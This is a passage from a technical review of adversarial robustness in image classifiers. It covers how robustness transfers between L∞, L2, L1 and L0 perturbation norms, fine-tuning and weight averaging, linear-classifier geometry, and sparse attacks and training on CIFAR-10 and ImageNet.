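The architecture can learn more robustness across norms than the weak transfers suggest. In Croce and Hein's experiments, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on all three norms reached 44.0% union robustness, twice the 22.1% of the best single-norm network. It scored 45.7% in L∞, 66.0% in L2 and 48.6% in L1, which is within three points of the single-norm references in L∞ and L2 but 10.9 points short in L1. Its clean accuracy was 80.4%, lower than that of any single-norm network. In the same tests, the network of Maini and colleagues reached 41.4% union robustness, compared with the published 47.0%. *S2O* (2026) reports record union accuracy for this architecture with a method that regularises the weights, but at different budgets, including an L2 budget of 1.5.

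### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

A network can quickly gain robustness in a new norm, even where almost none transfers from the original one. Croce and Hein took released networks and continued their adversarial training in another norm for three epochs, compared with the 80 epochs they had used to train their small networks. The WideResNet-70-16 networks below are much larger, and both their original training and their fine-tuning used extra images. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

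| Starting network | Fine-tuned in | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, L∞-trained | – | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| | L2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| | L1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16, L2-trained | – | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| | L∞ | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| | L1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, L1-trained | – | 87.1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
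| | L∞ | 82.7 | 44.2 | 66.6 | 25.4 |
| | L2 | 88.0 | 31.0 | 69.8 | 39.7 |

Three epochs of L1 training raised the L∞-trained WideResNet's L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%. This was 9.9 points above the previous best, which came from a much smaller network trained without extra images. The WideResNet's L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%, a loss of about half. The proportional loss was at least as large in the opposite direction, where L∞ training doubled the small network's L∞ accuracy but removed 58% of its L1 accuracy. These losses are only roughly comparable because the networks differ so much in size and training data.

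After L1 fine-tuning, the originally L∞-trained network has 33.9% accuracy against L∞ attacks, not much more than networks never trained on those attacks. The WideResNet-28-10 that Croce and Hein trained only on L1 attacks has 30.7%, and the L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 has 29.2% after L1 fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has therefore removed nearly all of the L∞ advantage that the first network gained from its original training.

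The small network kept more of its L1 robustness. After L∞ fine-tuning, it still had 25.4% accuracy under L1 attacks, compared with 6.3% for the same architecture trained only in L∞. Three epochs may have been too few to complete the shift to L∞ robustness, since its L∞ accuracy was also still about four points below the reference.

Dai and colleagues observed similar losses over a longer sequence, with ten epochs per step. They fine-tuned an L2-trained network on StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. L2 accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5%, and L∞ accuracy from 28.4% to 6.1%. They then fine-tuned the network on L∞ attacks alone. L∞ accuracy rose to 41.6% and L2 accuracy recovered to 70.5%, although neither fine-tuning step used an L2 attack. Accuracy under StAdv dropped from 54.5% to 11.2%. The L2 recovery is another case of strong transfer from L∞, but the original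 L2 training probably helped too, because a network trained only in L∞ reached 59.4% in L2.

Including the original attack in fine-tuning avoids most of the loss. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 on both L∞ and L1 attacks, its L∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points, compared with 31.7 points with L1 attacks alone. Its L1 accuracy reached 58.3%, 11.9 points lower than with L1 attacks alone. The same three-epoch fine-tuning gave an L∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18 a union robustness of 42.2%, close to the 44.0% from full training on three norms.

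### Do the norms share features?

The rise from 8.1% to 70.2% suggests that an L∞-trained network already computes features (internal responses to patterns in the image) that are useful against L1 attacks and only has to use them differently. If so, an undefended network should adapt more slowly. Croce and Hein tested this by fine-tuning two PreAct ResNet-18 networks, one L∞-trained and one undefended, on the mixture of L∞ and L1 attacks.

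| Starting network | Epochs | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained | 3 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 68.0 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| Undefended | 3 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 50.1 | 38.5 | 29.8 |
| L∞-trained | 15 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 69.5 | 52.1 | 43.2 |
| Undefended | 15 | 76.0 | 40.2 | 61.6 | 49.2 | 40.0 |

Starting from the L∞-trained network clearly helps. The initially undefended network still has lower union robustness after 15 epochs than the L∞-trained one had after three. In L1, the lead shrinks from 9.5 points to 2.9, so networks that were not robust beforehand can also make fast progress in that norm. The most lasting difference is in clean accuracy, where the initially undefended network remains 8.6 points behind.

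The experiment also can't separate the effect of shared features from a more general benefit of adversarial training. The L∞-trained network had already had full adversarial training, and half of the fine-tuning task was resisting L∞ attacks, which it had already been trained to do. Fine-tuning both networks on L1 attacks alone would be a fairer test of what L∞ training contributes to L1 robustness.

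Before fine-tuning, the L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 had an L1 accuracy of 34.6%, and the L∞-trained one had 8.1%. After three epochs of L1 training, they had 68.9% and 70.2%, a difference within sampling error for 1,000 test images. Croce and Hein had not expected this. Low transfer evidently doesn't make a network a poor starting point for fine-tuning, so it can't be used to measure how many useful features the network has.

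Further evidence comes from Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, who averaged the weights of networks with different kinds of robustness. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 in L∞, fine-tuned a copy in L1 for ten epochs, and mixed the two sets of weights:

θ = w · θ∞ + (1 − w) · θ∞→1

Here θ∞ stands for the original weights and θ∞→1 for the fine-tuned ones. As w goes from 1 to 0, L∞ accuracy falls and L1 accuracy rises gradually, with no collapse at intermediate values, so adjusting the weights continuously changes one kind of robustness into the other. This is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks, because the second network was fine-tuned from the first for only ten epochs. The method depends on this common origin, since the weights of the two networks have to correspond.

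How well the mixtures work also depends on the pair of norms. When one norm is L2, some mixtures are more robust than either original network, even in the norm that one of them was trained for. In one series, the highest L∞ accuracy came from 90% L∞-trained weights and 10% weights fine-tuned in L2. For L∞ and L1, training on both attacks together worked better than any mixture. Croce and colleagues take this as a hint that high robustness to both is harder to preserve when the attacks are more different. With all three norms, the best mixture reached 42.0% union robustness, compared with 47.2% for joint training.

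A more direct test of shared features would be to freeze the earlier layers of an L∞-trained network and train only the last layer on L1 attacks. Any large gain in L1 accuracy would then have to come from features the network already had.

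## What the geometry of norms explains

On CIFAR-10, robustness carries over well to L2 and poorly between L∞ and L1. A linear classifier shows much the same pattern and is simple enough that its robustness can be calculated exactly.

### Distance to a flat boundary

A two-class linear classifier computes a score w · x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value, and predicts a class from the sign of the score. The margin m is the absolute value of the score at a given image. An attacker has to move the score by m to change the prediction.

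The best perturbation has the same form as the steepest step in PGD, with w in place of the gradient. With a budget of ε, it changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights in L∞, ε times the Euclidean length of w in L2, and ε times the largest absolute weight in L1. In general, the Lp distance from the image to the decision boundary is

rₚ = m / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual of the Lp norm. L∞ and L1 are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. Risse and colleagues prove the formula for every p from 1 to ∞.

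Take a classifier with 100 input values and a margin of 1, and scale its weights so that w has a Euclidean length of 1. The distances then depend on how many values share the weight:

| Weights | Sum | Largest | L∞ distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten weights of 0.316 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 1 | 3.16 |
| A hundred weights of 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

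An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 fools the classifier with a hundred equal weights but not the one with a single weight, while an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 does the reverse. The L2 distances are equal only because of the scaling. The ratio of the L1 distance to the L∞ distance doesn't depend on scaling, and it rises from 1 in the first row to 100 in the last, so the conversion rate between L1 and L∞ budgets depends on the linear classifier.

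### What each training norm rewards

An attacker with budget ε can shrink a linear classifier's margin on a correctly classified image from m to m − ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. Adversarial training of the classifier therefore amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on this norm.

Suppose the classifier has a total weight of 1 to distribute. It can put all of it on one value or 0.1 on each of ten. L∞ training penalises the sum of the weights, which is 1 either way, so the classifier gains nothing by spreading the weight and can concentrate it on the few most informative values. L2 training penalises the length of the weight vector, which falls from 1 to 0.32 when the weight is spread. L1 training penalises only the largest weight, which falls from 1 to 0.1. L1 training therefore favours many small weights most strongly, L∞ training favours a few large ones, and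 L2 training lies between them.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes the L1 case in the same way. When each extra feature changed counts against the attacker, the best penalty is the largest absolute weight, and a strong penalty pushes all the weights towards the same small size. The paper also proposes a compromise that penalises a mixture of the sum of the absolute weights and the largest one.

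Deep networks have no single vector w, but near a given image, the gradient of the score with respect to that image plays the same role. The single-weight threshold filters in Mądry's L∞-trained MNIST network are a suggestive parallel, although they also depend on MNIST's nearly binary pixels.

### A task in which L∞ and L1 robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for one artificial task, no classifier can do well against both L∞ and L1 attacks. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for a constant α, so each is almost useless alone when d is large. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift all the weak features to match the distribution of the other class. An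 L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse x₀. Consider an input whose strong feature comes from class +1 and whose weak features come from class −1. It could be a +1 example after the L∞ attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, and the two cases have identical distributions. Any prediction is wrong in one of them, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can add up to at most 100%, which is also the total from always predicting +1. The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to L2, which is its own dual.

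The theorem doesn't settle the matter for images, because its task gives a classifier only two kinds of evidence: a single feature that an L1 attacker can reverse, or many features that an L∞ attacker can. An image may also contain patterns of moderate contrast that cover a moderate number of pixels, which are hard for either attacker to remove. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data. Their CIFAR-10 results also rule out complete exclusivity at the budgets they used. The network they trained on the worse of the two attacks kept 65.7% accuracy under L∞ attack and 62.5% under L1 attack, which add up to 128%.

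That network still did worse in each norm than a network trained in that norm alone, but the cause of this trade-off is less clear. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that it may have memorised more of them because it failed to find features robust to both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the trade-off, though it could not in the artificial task.

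### Two balls and their convex hull

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, worked out how much L2 robustness follows if a classifier resists all L1 perturbations up to 12 and all L∞ perturbations up to 8/255. They gave one answer for any classifier and another for an affine classifier (a linear score plus a constant).

For an arbitrary classifier, only the two balls themselves are safe. The L2 guarantee ends at the shortest perturbation that lies outside both. Such a perturbation needs at least one entry larger than 8/255 and a total size above 12. The cheapest way to achieve this in L2 is to set one entry to 8/255 and spread the rest of the 12 evenly over the other 3,071 entries:

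√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) ) ≈ 0.218

Croce and Hein's 2022 study gives an L2 radius of 0.2188, using a slightly simpler upper bound. Either figure is less than half the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The L1 ball alone guarantees 0.217, so adding the L∞ ball barely increases the guaranteed radius.

An affine classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if both balls lie on the same side of it, every line segment between them does too. The safe region therefore grows from the union of the balls to their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both.

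The dual norms give the radius of the largest L2 ball inside this hull. Robustness in the L1 ball means no weight exceeds m/ε₁ in absolute value. Robustness in the L∞ ball means the absolute values of the weights add up to at most m/ε∞. The L2 distance is m divided by the L2 norm of w, so the least L2-robust classifier has the largest L2 norm that these two limits allow.

For a fixed sum, w is longest when the weights are as concentrated as possible. The cap on individual weights stops the concentration when ε₁/ε∞ weights have reached it. At the usual budgets, this ratio is 12 × 255/8 = 382.5, so the worst case has 382 weights at the cap, one at half the cap and zeros elsewhere. The sum of squares is then

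(m/ε₁)² × (382 + 0.5²) = (m/ε₁)² × 382.25

and the L2 distance is

r₂ = ε₁ / √382.25 = 12 / 19.55 ≈ 0.614

Croce and Hein (2022) report 0.6178 for the same formula and budgets, apparently because of a small arithmetic error. The difference doesn't matter here because both values are above 0.5. Ignoring the half weight gives the approximation r₂ ≈ √(ε₁ · ε∞).

The hull radius is nearly three times the union radius. It depends on the budgets but not on the number of pixels, whereas the union radius shrinks as images get larger. With Singh's ImageNet budgets of 4/255 in L∞ and 75 in L1, the hull radius is only 1.08, about half the corresponding L2 budget of 2.

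### Testing the prediction on networks

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the space of images into regions and computes an affine function within each. The hull calculation is exact only if one region contains both balls, which is not guaranteed at the usual perturbation sizes. Croce and Hein therefore present it as a conjecture for networks, and several experiments are relevant to it.

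Tramèr and Boneh attacked their CIFAR-10 network with mixtures of L∞ and L1 perturbations. A mixture uses a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other, so the mixtures fill exactly the convex hull of the two balls. The network kept 61.1% accuracy against the union of the two balls and 58.0% against mixtures. Most of its robustness therefore extends to the hull, as it would for an affine classifier, though a better mixed attack might lower the second figure. But in a variant of Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, a nonlinear classifier can resist the union, while no classifier can resist the mixtures.

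Croce and Hein tested the consequence for L2. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using either an L1 or an L∞ attack for each batch and never an L2 attack. Its accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 was 66.4%, about midway between the networks trained on L1 alone and on L2 alone. The benefit is clearer in the drop from clean accuracy under L2 attacks, which was 15.5 points for this network and 20 to 21 for the other two.

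If robustness to L1 and L∞ attacks implies robustness to L2 attacks, then including L2 attacks in training should add nothing. For an affine classifier, the strongest L2 perturbation of size 0.5 never does more damage than the stronger of the L1 and L∞ attacks, because the L2 ball lies inside the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls. Croce and Hein trained on the worst of the three attacks for each image and recorded which one gave the highest loss. L∞ attacks did most often, L1 attacks did a third to a quarter as often, and L2 attacks almost never did.

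Croce and Hein also varied the budgets while holding the L2 radius predicted from the hull fixed. They fine-tuned copies of an L∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18 for three epochs on L∞ and L1 attacks, with budgets ranging from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The product of the two budgets stayed the same, but the union radius ranged from about 0.13 to 0.44. The copies had similar L2 robustness curves, which should have differed widely if only the union mattered. Croce and Hein attribute the small differences to clean accuracy.

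This is good evidence against the union radius but weaker evidence for the hull radius, because all the copies came from one network that already had 59.8% accuracy at the L2 budget, and three epochs may not have been enough to separate them. A complete test would also include pairs of budgets with different products, to check that the L2 curve moves with the predicted radius.

Provable robustness provides a check that weak attacks can't distort. In 2019, Croce and Hein trained small networks with a penalty that pushes the decision boundary and the borders of each affine region away from the training images, measuring distance only in L1 and L∞. On CIFAR-10, verification software guaranteed 46.4% accuracy for their network at an L2 budget of 0.1. A network trained with another method for provable L2 robustness reached 50.7%, and one trained with the same method for L∞ reached 33.9% in L2.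 However, this budget is only a fifth of the usual one, and Croce and Hein's network had a clean accuracy of just 53%.

### Where the attacks end up

The linear model also implies that L∞ and L1 attackers use very different perturbations. Croce and Hein ran PGD in each norm on undefended networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and counted how many of the adversarial examples also lay within the budget of the other norm. They found none in either direction on any of the four datasets.

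The budgets on CIFAR-10 were small, at 2 in L1 and 2/255 in L∞. Half of the result is close to inevitable, because an L∞ perturbation that moves every value by 2/255 has an L1 size of 24, twelve times the L1 budget. The other half is more informative, because an L1 perturbation of size 2 would fit inside the L∞ ball if it were spread evenly over 255 or more values. Croce and Hein note that most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L∞ ball, but the attacks found their adversarial examples in the small part outside it.

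Adversarial training may change which perturbations attacks find. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks with p near 1 altered a much larger share of the pixels when the target network had been trained on attacks with p between 1 and 2. The larger budgets needed to fool such a network may explain part of the increase.

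Overlap on an undefended network is a poor predictor of guarantees on a robustly trained one. On MNIST, all the L2 adversarial examples that Croce and Hein found lay inside the L∞ ball. Yet for networks trained to be provably robust in L∞, verification could guarantee correct answers under L2 attack for less than 1% of images, even where attacks seldom succeeded.

### Predictions and gaps

The geometry accounts well for the middle position of L2. For any linear classifier, the L1 distance from an image to the decision boundary multiplied by the L∞ distance is at most the square of the L2 distance. The usual L1 and L∞ budgets multiply to 0.376, while the square of the L2 budget is 0.25. A linear classifier that is only just robust at the L2 budget on an image can therefore be robust at one of the other two budgets but not both. This is consistent with L2-trained networks being partially robust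 in both of the other norms.

The linear model also explains why L1 training gives limited L∞ robustness. L1 training pushes the weights towards equal size, which is the worst arrangement against an attacker who can change every value. With equal weights, a linear classifier has no more L∞ robustness than containment guarantees. Conversely, L∞ training favours concentrated weights, which an L1 attacker can exploit. But this argument is the same in both directions, so it doesn't explain why transfer from L∞ to L1 is so much weaker on CIFAR-10 than transfer from L1 to L∞. Part of the reason may be that the attack budgets for the two norms aren't equally hard to defend against.

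The linear model also does not predict how much L2 robustness L∞ training will bring. A linear classifier with an L∞ distance of exactly 8/255 would have an L2 distance of 0.5 if it put equal weights on 254 of the 3,072 input values. With equal weights on 383, it would also have an L1 distance of 12. Croce and Hein's L∞-trained network keeps 59.7% accuracy in L2 and 6.3% in L1, although the two counts are close enough that one might expect L∞ training to help in both norms or in neither.

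Uneven weights could reconcile the two figures. If one value carries 1% of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the L2 distance is 1.53, three times the L2 budget, while the L1 distance is 3.1, about a quarter of the L1 budget. One unusually large weight is enough to ruin L1 robustness but affects L2 robustness much less. The observed pattern is compatible with the geometry, but predicting it would require measuring how a trained network's gradients are distributed over the pixels.

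When a classifier's boundary is curved, the relation between its robustness in different norms can depend on where the data lie. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* examines a classifier in two dimensions whose boundary is a parabola. For two of three data distributions, the robustness curves in different norms have different shapes, while for the third they are almost identical. The paper concludes that studying linear classifiers is not enough to understand robustness in general.

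The radii depend only on the budgets and the number of input values, so they are the same for every network that takes images of a given size. On ImageNet, however, some L∞-trained transformers have more than twice the L2 accuracy of L∞-trained ResNet-50s at the same budget.

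## Attacks that change only a few pixels

An L0 attacker can change only a few pixels but can change each by any amount. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives broken pixels on LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical examples.

The budget can count either pixels or colour values. With a budget of 20 pixels, an attacker can change up to 60 values, but only in 20 pixels. A budget of 60 values is larger, because the attacker can also change one value in each of 60 pixels. The budgets below count pixels unless stated otherwise.

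### Choosing positions as well as values

Under an L∞, L2 or L1 limit, the average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so the set of allowed perturbations is convex. The L0 set is not convex, because if the limit is 20 pixels, two perturbations that each change 20 pixels with none in common have an average that changes 40. When PGD returns to the L0 set after a step, it keeps the changes to 20 pixels and undoes the rest, which can cancel much of the step's progress.

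An L0 attacker can choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image in more than 10⁴¹ ways. The gradient gives limited help with this choice because it measures the effect of a small change to each pixel, while the attacker can make a pixel fully black or white.

Early L0 attacks include Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, the one-pixel attack, SparseFool, and Croce and Hein's CornerSearch and PGD₀. CornerSearch needs no gradients but is very slow. PGD₀ applies PGD directly to the L0 set and easily gets stuck.

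*Sparse-RS* (2020) uses random search instead of the gradient. It starts by giving a random set of pixels random extreme colours. In each iteration, it swaps some of these pixels for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours and queries the network. It keeps the new perturbation only if the change brings the network closer to a mistake. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, brings gradients back by separating positions from values. It writes the perturbation as

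δ = p · m

where p holds a proposed change for every colour value and m is a mask with a 1 at each selected pixel and a 0 elsewhere. The changes in p only have to keep the image between 0 and 1, so the attack updates them with the sign step from L∞ PGD. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack keeps a continuous score m̃ for each pixel and updates the scores instead:

m̃ ← m̃ + β · g / ‖g‖₂

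Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and β is the step size. The mask consists of the highest-scoring pixels, up to the budget. Since this selection is not always differentiable, the attack computes g as if a smooth sigmoid function had produced the mask.

Sparse-PGD has two versions of the update for p. One changes only the selected pixels. The other updates all pixels, weighting each by the sigmoid of its score, so a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a harmful colour. In both versions, small changes in the scores often leave the mask unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

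Zhong and Liu measured how much these parts matter by attacking an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left 49.4% accuracy. Separating positions from values weakened the attack, leaving 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores reduced accuracy to 33.9%, and drawing new scores when the mask got stuck reduced it to 18.1%.

The Sparse-AutoAttack test suite follows the design of AutoAttack. It runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. On another L1-trained network, with attacks allowed to change up to 20 pixels, accuracy was 65.4% under SparseFool, 39.8% under PGD₀, 32.3% under CornerSearch, 25.0% under Sparse-RS and 16.9% under the full suite.

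### Why L1 training should help

Changing four pixels in all three colour channels gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of at most 4 × 3 = 12, which is the usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10. A network that resisted every perturbation within that budget would therefore resist every four-pixel attack. L∞ and L2 training don't offer this guarantee, because changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 already takes twice the usual L2 budget and about 32 times the usual L∞ budget.

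Most L0 tests allow many more than four pixels to change. Changing 20 pixels can produce an L1 distance of up to 60, or 30 if each value moves by half its range. Any robustness at that budget is again transfer beyond what containment guarantees.

The linear classifier gives another reason to expect L1 training to help against these attacks. If pixel values had no limits, an L0 attacker would gain most by changing the values with the largest weights, and L1 training penalises the largest weight. *Sparse-RS* compares an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network with an L2-trained one under attacks that can change either 24 pixels or 24 individual colour values. The L1-trained network is less vulnerable to both, especially the attack on individual values. This is consistent with the L1 size of the changes, which is at most 24 for 24 values but up to 72 for 24 pixels, since each pixel has three values.

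### Scattered pixels, patches and frames

Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with three attacks of this kind. The L0 attack was Sparse-RS, with a budget of 18 pixels and 10,000 queries. The other two used PGD, one to change a 5 × 5 patch anywhere in the image and the other to change a one-pixel-wide frame around its edge. The figures are accuracies in per cent on 1,000 images.

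| Training norm | 18 pixels | 5 × 5 patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| L∞ | 7.3 | 21.6 | 26.2 |
| L2 | 13.2 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| L1 | 40.9 | 41.3 | 21.1 |

L1 training gives by far the most robustness to attacks that change scattered pixels or patches. The L2-trained network is 59% as accurate as the L1-trained network under L1 attacks, but only 32% as accurate under the L0 attack.

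Of the networks trained on a single norm, the L∞-trained one does best against frames. Croce and Hein don't explain this, but a likely reason follows from the linear classifier. A frame covers 124 pixels, or 372 colour values, and the attacker can't choose where to put it. The damage therefore depends on the sum of the absolute weights around the edge rather than on the few largest weights in the image, and L∞ training keeps such sums small. Networks trained on more than one norm do even better against frames, at 29.3% to 32.7%, and nearly match the L1-trained network in L0, at 35.1% to 39.7%.

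### What stronger attacks leave

Zhong and Liu tested published CIFAR-10 networks with Sparse-AutoAttack at three budgets. The networks below are all PreAct ResNet-18s but differ in training data and methods. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training norm | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 87.4 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| L2 | 90.6 | 34.5 | 16.6 | 7.2 |
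| L1 | 80.7 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 16.9 |

The order is the same as in Croce and Hein's test. An undefended ResNet-18 keeps 0.5% accuracy when an attack changes 10 pixels and 0% at 15 or 20, so even L∞ training helps at small budgets. On MNIST, by contrast, Schott and colleagues found the L∞-trained network less robust in L0 than an undefended one.

Larger L2-trained networks narrow the gap. The best one, a WideResNet-28-10, keeps 43.8% at 10 pixels and 14.1% at 20, close to the much smaller L1-trained network. On CIFAR-100 at 10 pixels, the L∞-trained networks keep 6.1% to 11.6%, while the two L1-trained ones keep 17.3% and 18.5%.

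These results suggest that Croce and Hein's 40.9% for L1 training is too high, because they used Sparse-RS alone, which overestimates accuracy most on L1-trained networks. At 20 pixels, accuracy under the full suite is lower than under Sparse-RS alone by about 8 points for the L1-trained networks, about 5 points for the L2-trained ones and 1 or 2 points for the L∞-trained ones. In the table above, L1 training leads L∞ training by 11.6 points under the full suite, but the lead would be 18.9 points under Sparse-RS alone.

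Sparse-RS found that the generative MNIST model proposed by Schott and colleagues was less robust to L0 attacks than previously believed.

### Training on L0 attacks

For years there was no L0-trained network suitable as a reference, much as in L1. Two versions of training on PGD₀ produced networks that looked robust to that attack, with 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy when it could change up to 20 pixels. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 2.4% and 4.5%, lower than that of all four L∞-trained networks in the same comparison.

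Zhong and Liu instead trained networks on 20 steps of Sparse-PGD. Their best method, sTRADES, uses the TRADES loss and reached 61.7% robust accuracy at 20 pixels, with 89.8% clean accuracy. Like single-step L1 training, it needs a larger budget in training than in testing. Training at 20 pixels gave only 34.0% robust accuracy, and the best result came from training at 120.

The 61.7% comes almost entirely from Sparse-RS, which left 61.8% on its own. The two versions of Sparse-PGD left 81.7% and 84.6%, a clear sign of gradient masking. Zhong and Liu note that Sparse-RS is still improving at 10,000 iterations, so a longer search would probably find more adversarial examples.

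Their patch results suggest that the reported accuracy at 20 pixels is too high. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so the 20-pixel budget allows every such perturbation. What appears to be the same network, judging by its clean accuracy, keeps only 46.7% accuracy under the patch attack. If it is the same network, its true accuracy at 20 pixels can't be higher. The gap is much larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, where an L0-trained network keeps 61.2% accuracy at 200 pixels but only 10.0% against two 10 × 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels.

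Zhong and Liu attribute the patch results to the difficulty of resisting perturbations that were absent from training. But these patches are allowed under the L0 threat model, so the results also mean that Sparse-AutoAttack misses many successful L0 perturbations. Training on two 3 × 3 patches raised accuracy against them to 72.3%, which suggests that L0 training rarely produced such compact perturbations. Even at 46.7%, the L0-trained network would still be well ahead of the L1-trained network, which had 16.9% accuracy at 20 pixels.

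Other attacks may tighten these estimates. *σ-zero* (2024) proposes another gradient-based attack for L0, and Scionis and colleagues include L0 in their attack ensembles. They note that available robustness benchmarks do not cover sparse perturbations.

It is less clear how well L0 training carries over to the other norms. Even a tiny L∞, L2 or L1 ball includes perturbations that change every pixel, so the L0 ball doesn't contain it and containment gives no guarantee of robustness. The linear classifier suggests some benefit in L1, because L0 training also penalises large weights, and less benefit in L∞. *Sparse-PGD* doesn't test this prediction, because it doesn't report L∞, L2 or L1 accuracies for its L0-trained networks.

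### Why L0 training is unstable

Single-step L0 training suffers from catastrophic overfitting because the attack chooses the wrong pixels, which no adjustment of their values can fix. In L∞ and L2, by contrast, a single-step attack can overshoot, so that a smaller perturbation in the same direction would still fool the network. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* tests whether this also happens in L0 by scaling down single-step perturbations. For a network trained on 20-pixel perturbations, accuracy was 90.4% at full strength and never fell below 69.1% at any strength tested. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0%.

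The choice of pixels also makes the training loss uneven. A small change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful. The network then trains on a very different perturbation, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights can jump. The paper bounds the change in this gradient between two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ by

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B

where A is a constant and B grows with the distance between the worst perturbations for the two sets. B doesn't vanish as the weights move closer together.

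At typical CIFAR-10 training budgets, the Euclidean distance between two allowed perturbations can be much larger under an L0 budget than under the others. The calculated maximum is 1 for L2 at 0.5, about 3.5 for L∞ at 8/255, 6.9 for L1 at 24, and 26.8 for L0 at 120 pixels. In the paper's measurements, the L0 loss had sharper curvature than the losses for the other three norms, even when the attacker could change only one pixel.

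The proposed remedy, Fast-LS-L0, smooths the loss by training on a mixture of the losses for clean and attacked images and by replacing the single correct label with a soft label, which spreads some probability over other classes according to the network's predictions. In single-step training at 20 pixels, a simple mixture of losses reached only 2.6% robust accuracy, while soft labels from the network's past predictions reached 29.3%. The full method, which also adds random noise to the training images, reached 63.0% in 50 minutes of training. Twenty-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% but took more than five hours. The 63.0% and 65.5% figures come from Sparse-AutoAttack without a separate patch test, so they may be too high as well.

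## ImageNet: architecture, pre-training and the choice of training norm

On ImageNet, two networks can be about equally robust to L∞ attacks but differ widely in their robustness to L2 and L1 attacks. In 2021, Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, against L∞ attacks. Singh and colleagues later tested both with AutoAttack. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, the ResNet-50 kept 35.5% accuracy and the ViT-S kept 36.6%. At an L2 budget of 2, they kept 18.2% and 41.4%, and at an L1 budget of 75, they kept 3.9% and 21.8%.

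A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over the image, so each layer combines only nearby pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch use information from every other patch. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet that borrows some design choices from transformers but uses no attention. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained ConvNeXts and transformers in L∞ only, at 4/255, to find out which design choices also improve robustness in L2 and L1. They used two steps of AutoAttack's improved PGD per training image and tested on 5,000 validation images.

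### The stem

The stem, the first few layers of the network, was the design choice that mattered most. A patch stem cuts the image into squares that don't overlap and applies the same linear map to each. The squares are 16 × 16 pixels in the transformers and 4 × 4 in ConvNeXt.

A convolutional stem shrinks the image by the same factor in several smaller stages. In each stage, 3 × 3 filters move across the image two pixels at a time, so neighbouring positions overlap and the resolution halves. A normalisation and a nonlinear function follow each stage. Four stages replace the 16 × 16 patches, and two replace the 4 × 4 patches. In ConvNeXt-T, the smallest ConvNeXt in the study, the convolutional stem adds 0.1% more weights and 2.9% more computation.

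The first comparison uses basic training, 50 epochs from random weights with random cropping as the only data augmentation. It includes an isotropic ConvNeXt, which splits the image into 16 × 16 patches like a transformer but uses convolutions instead of attention. Accuracies are in per cent.

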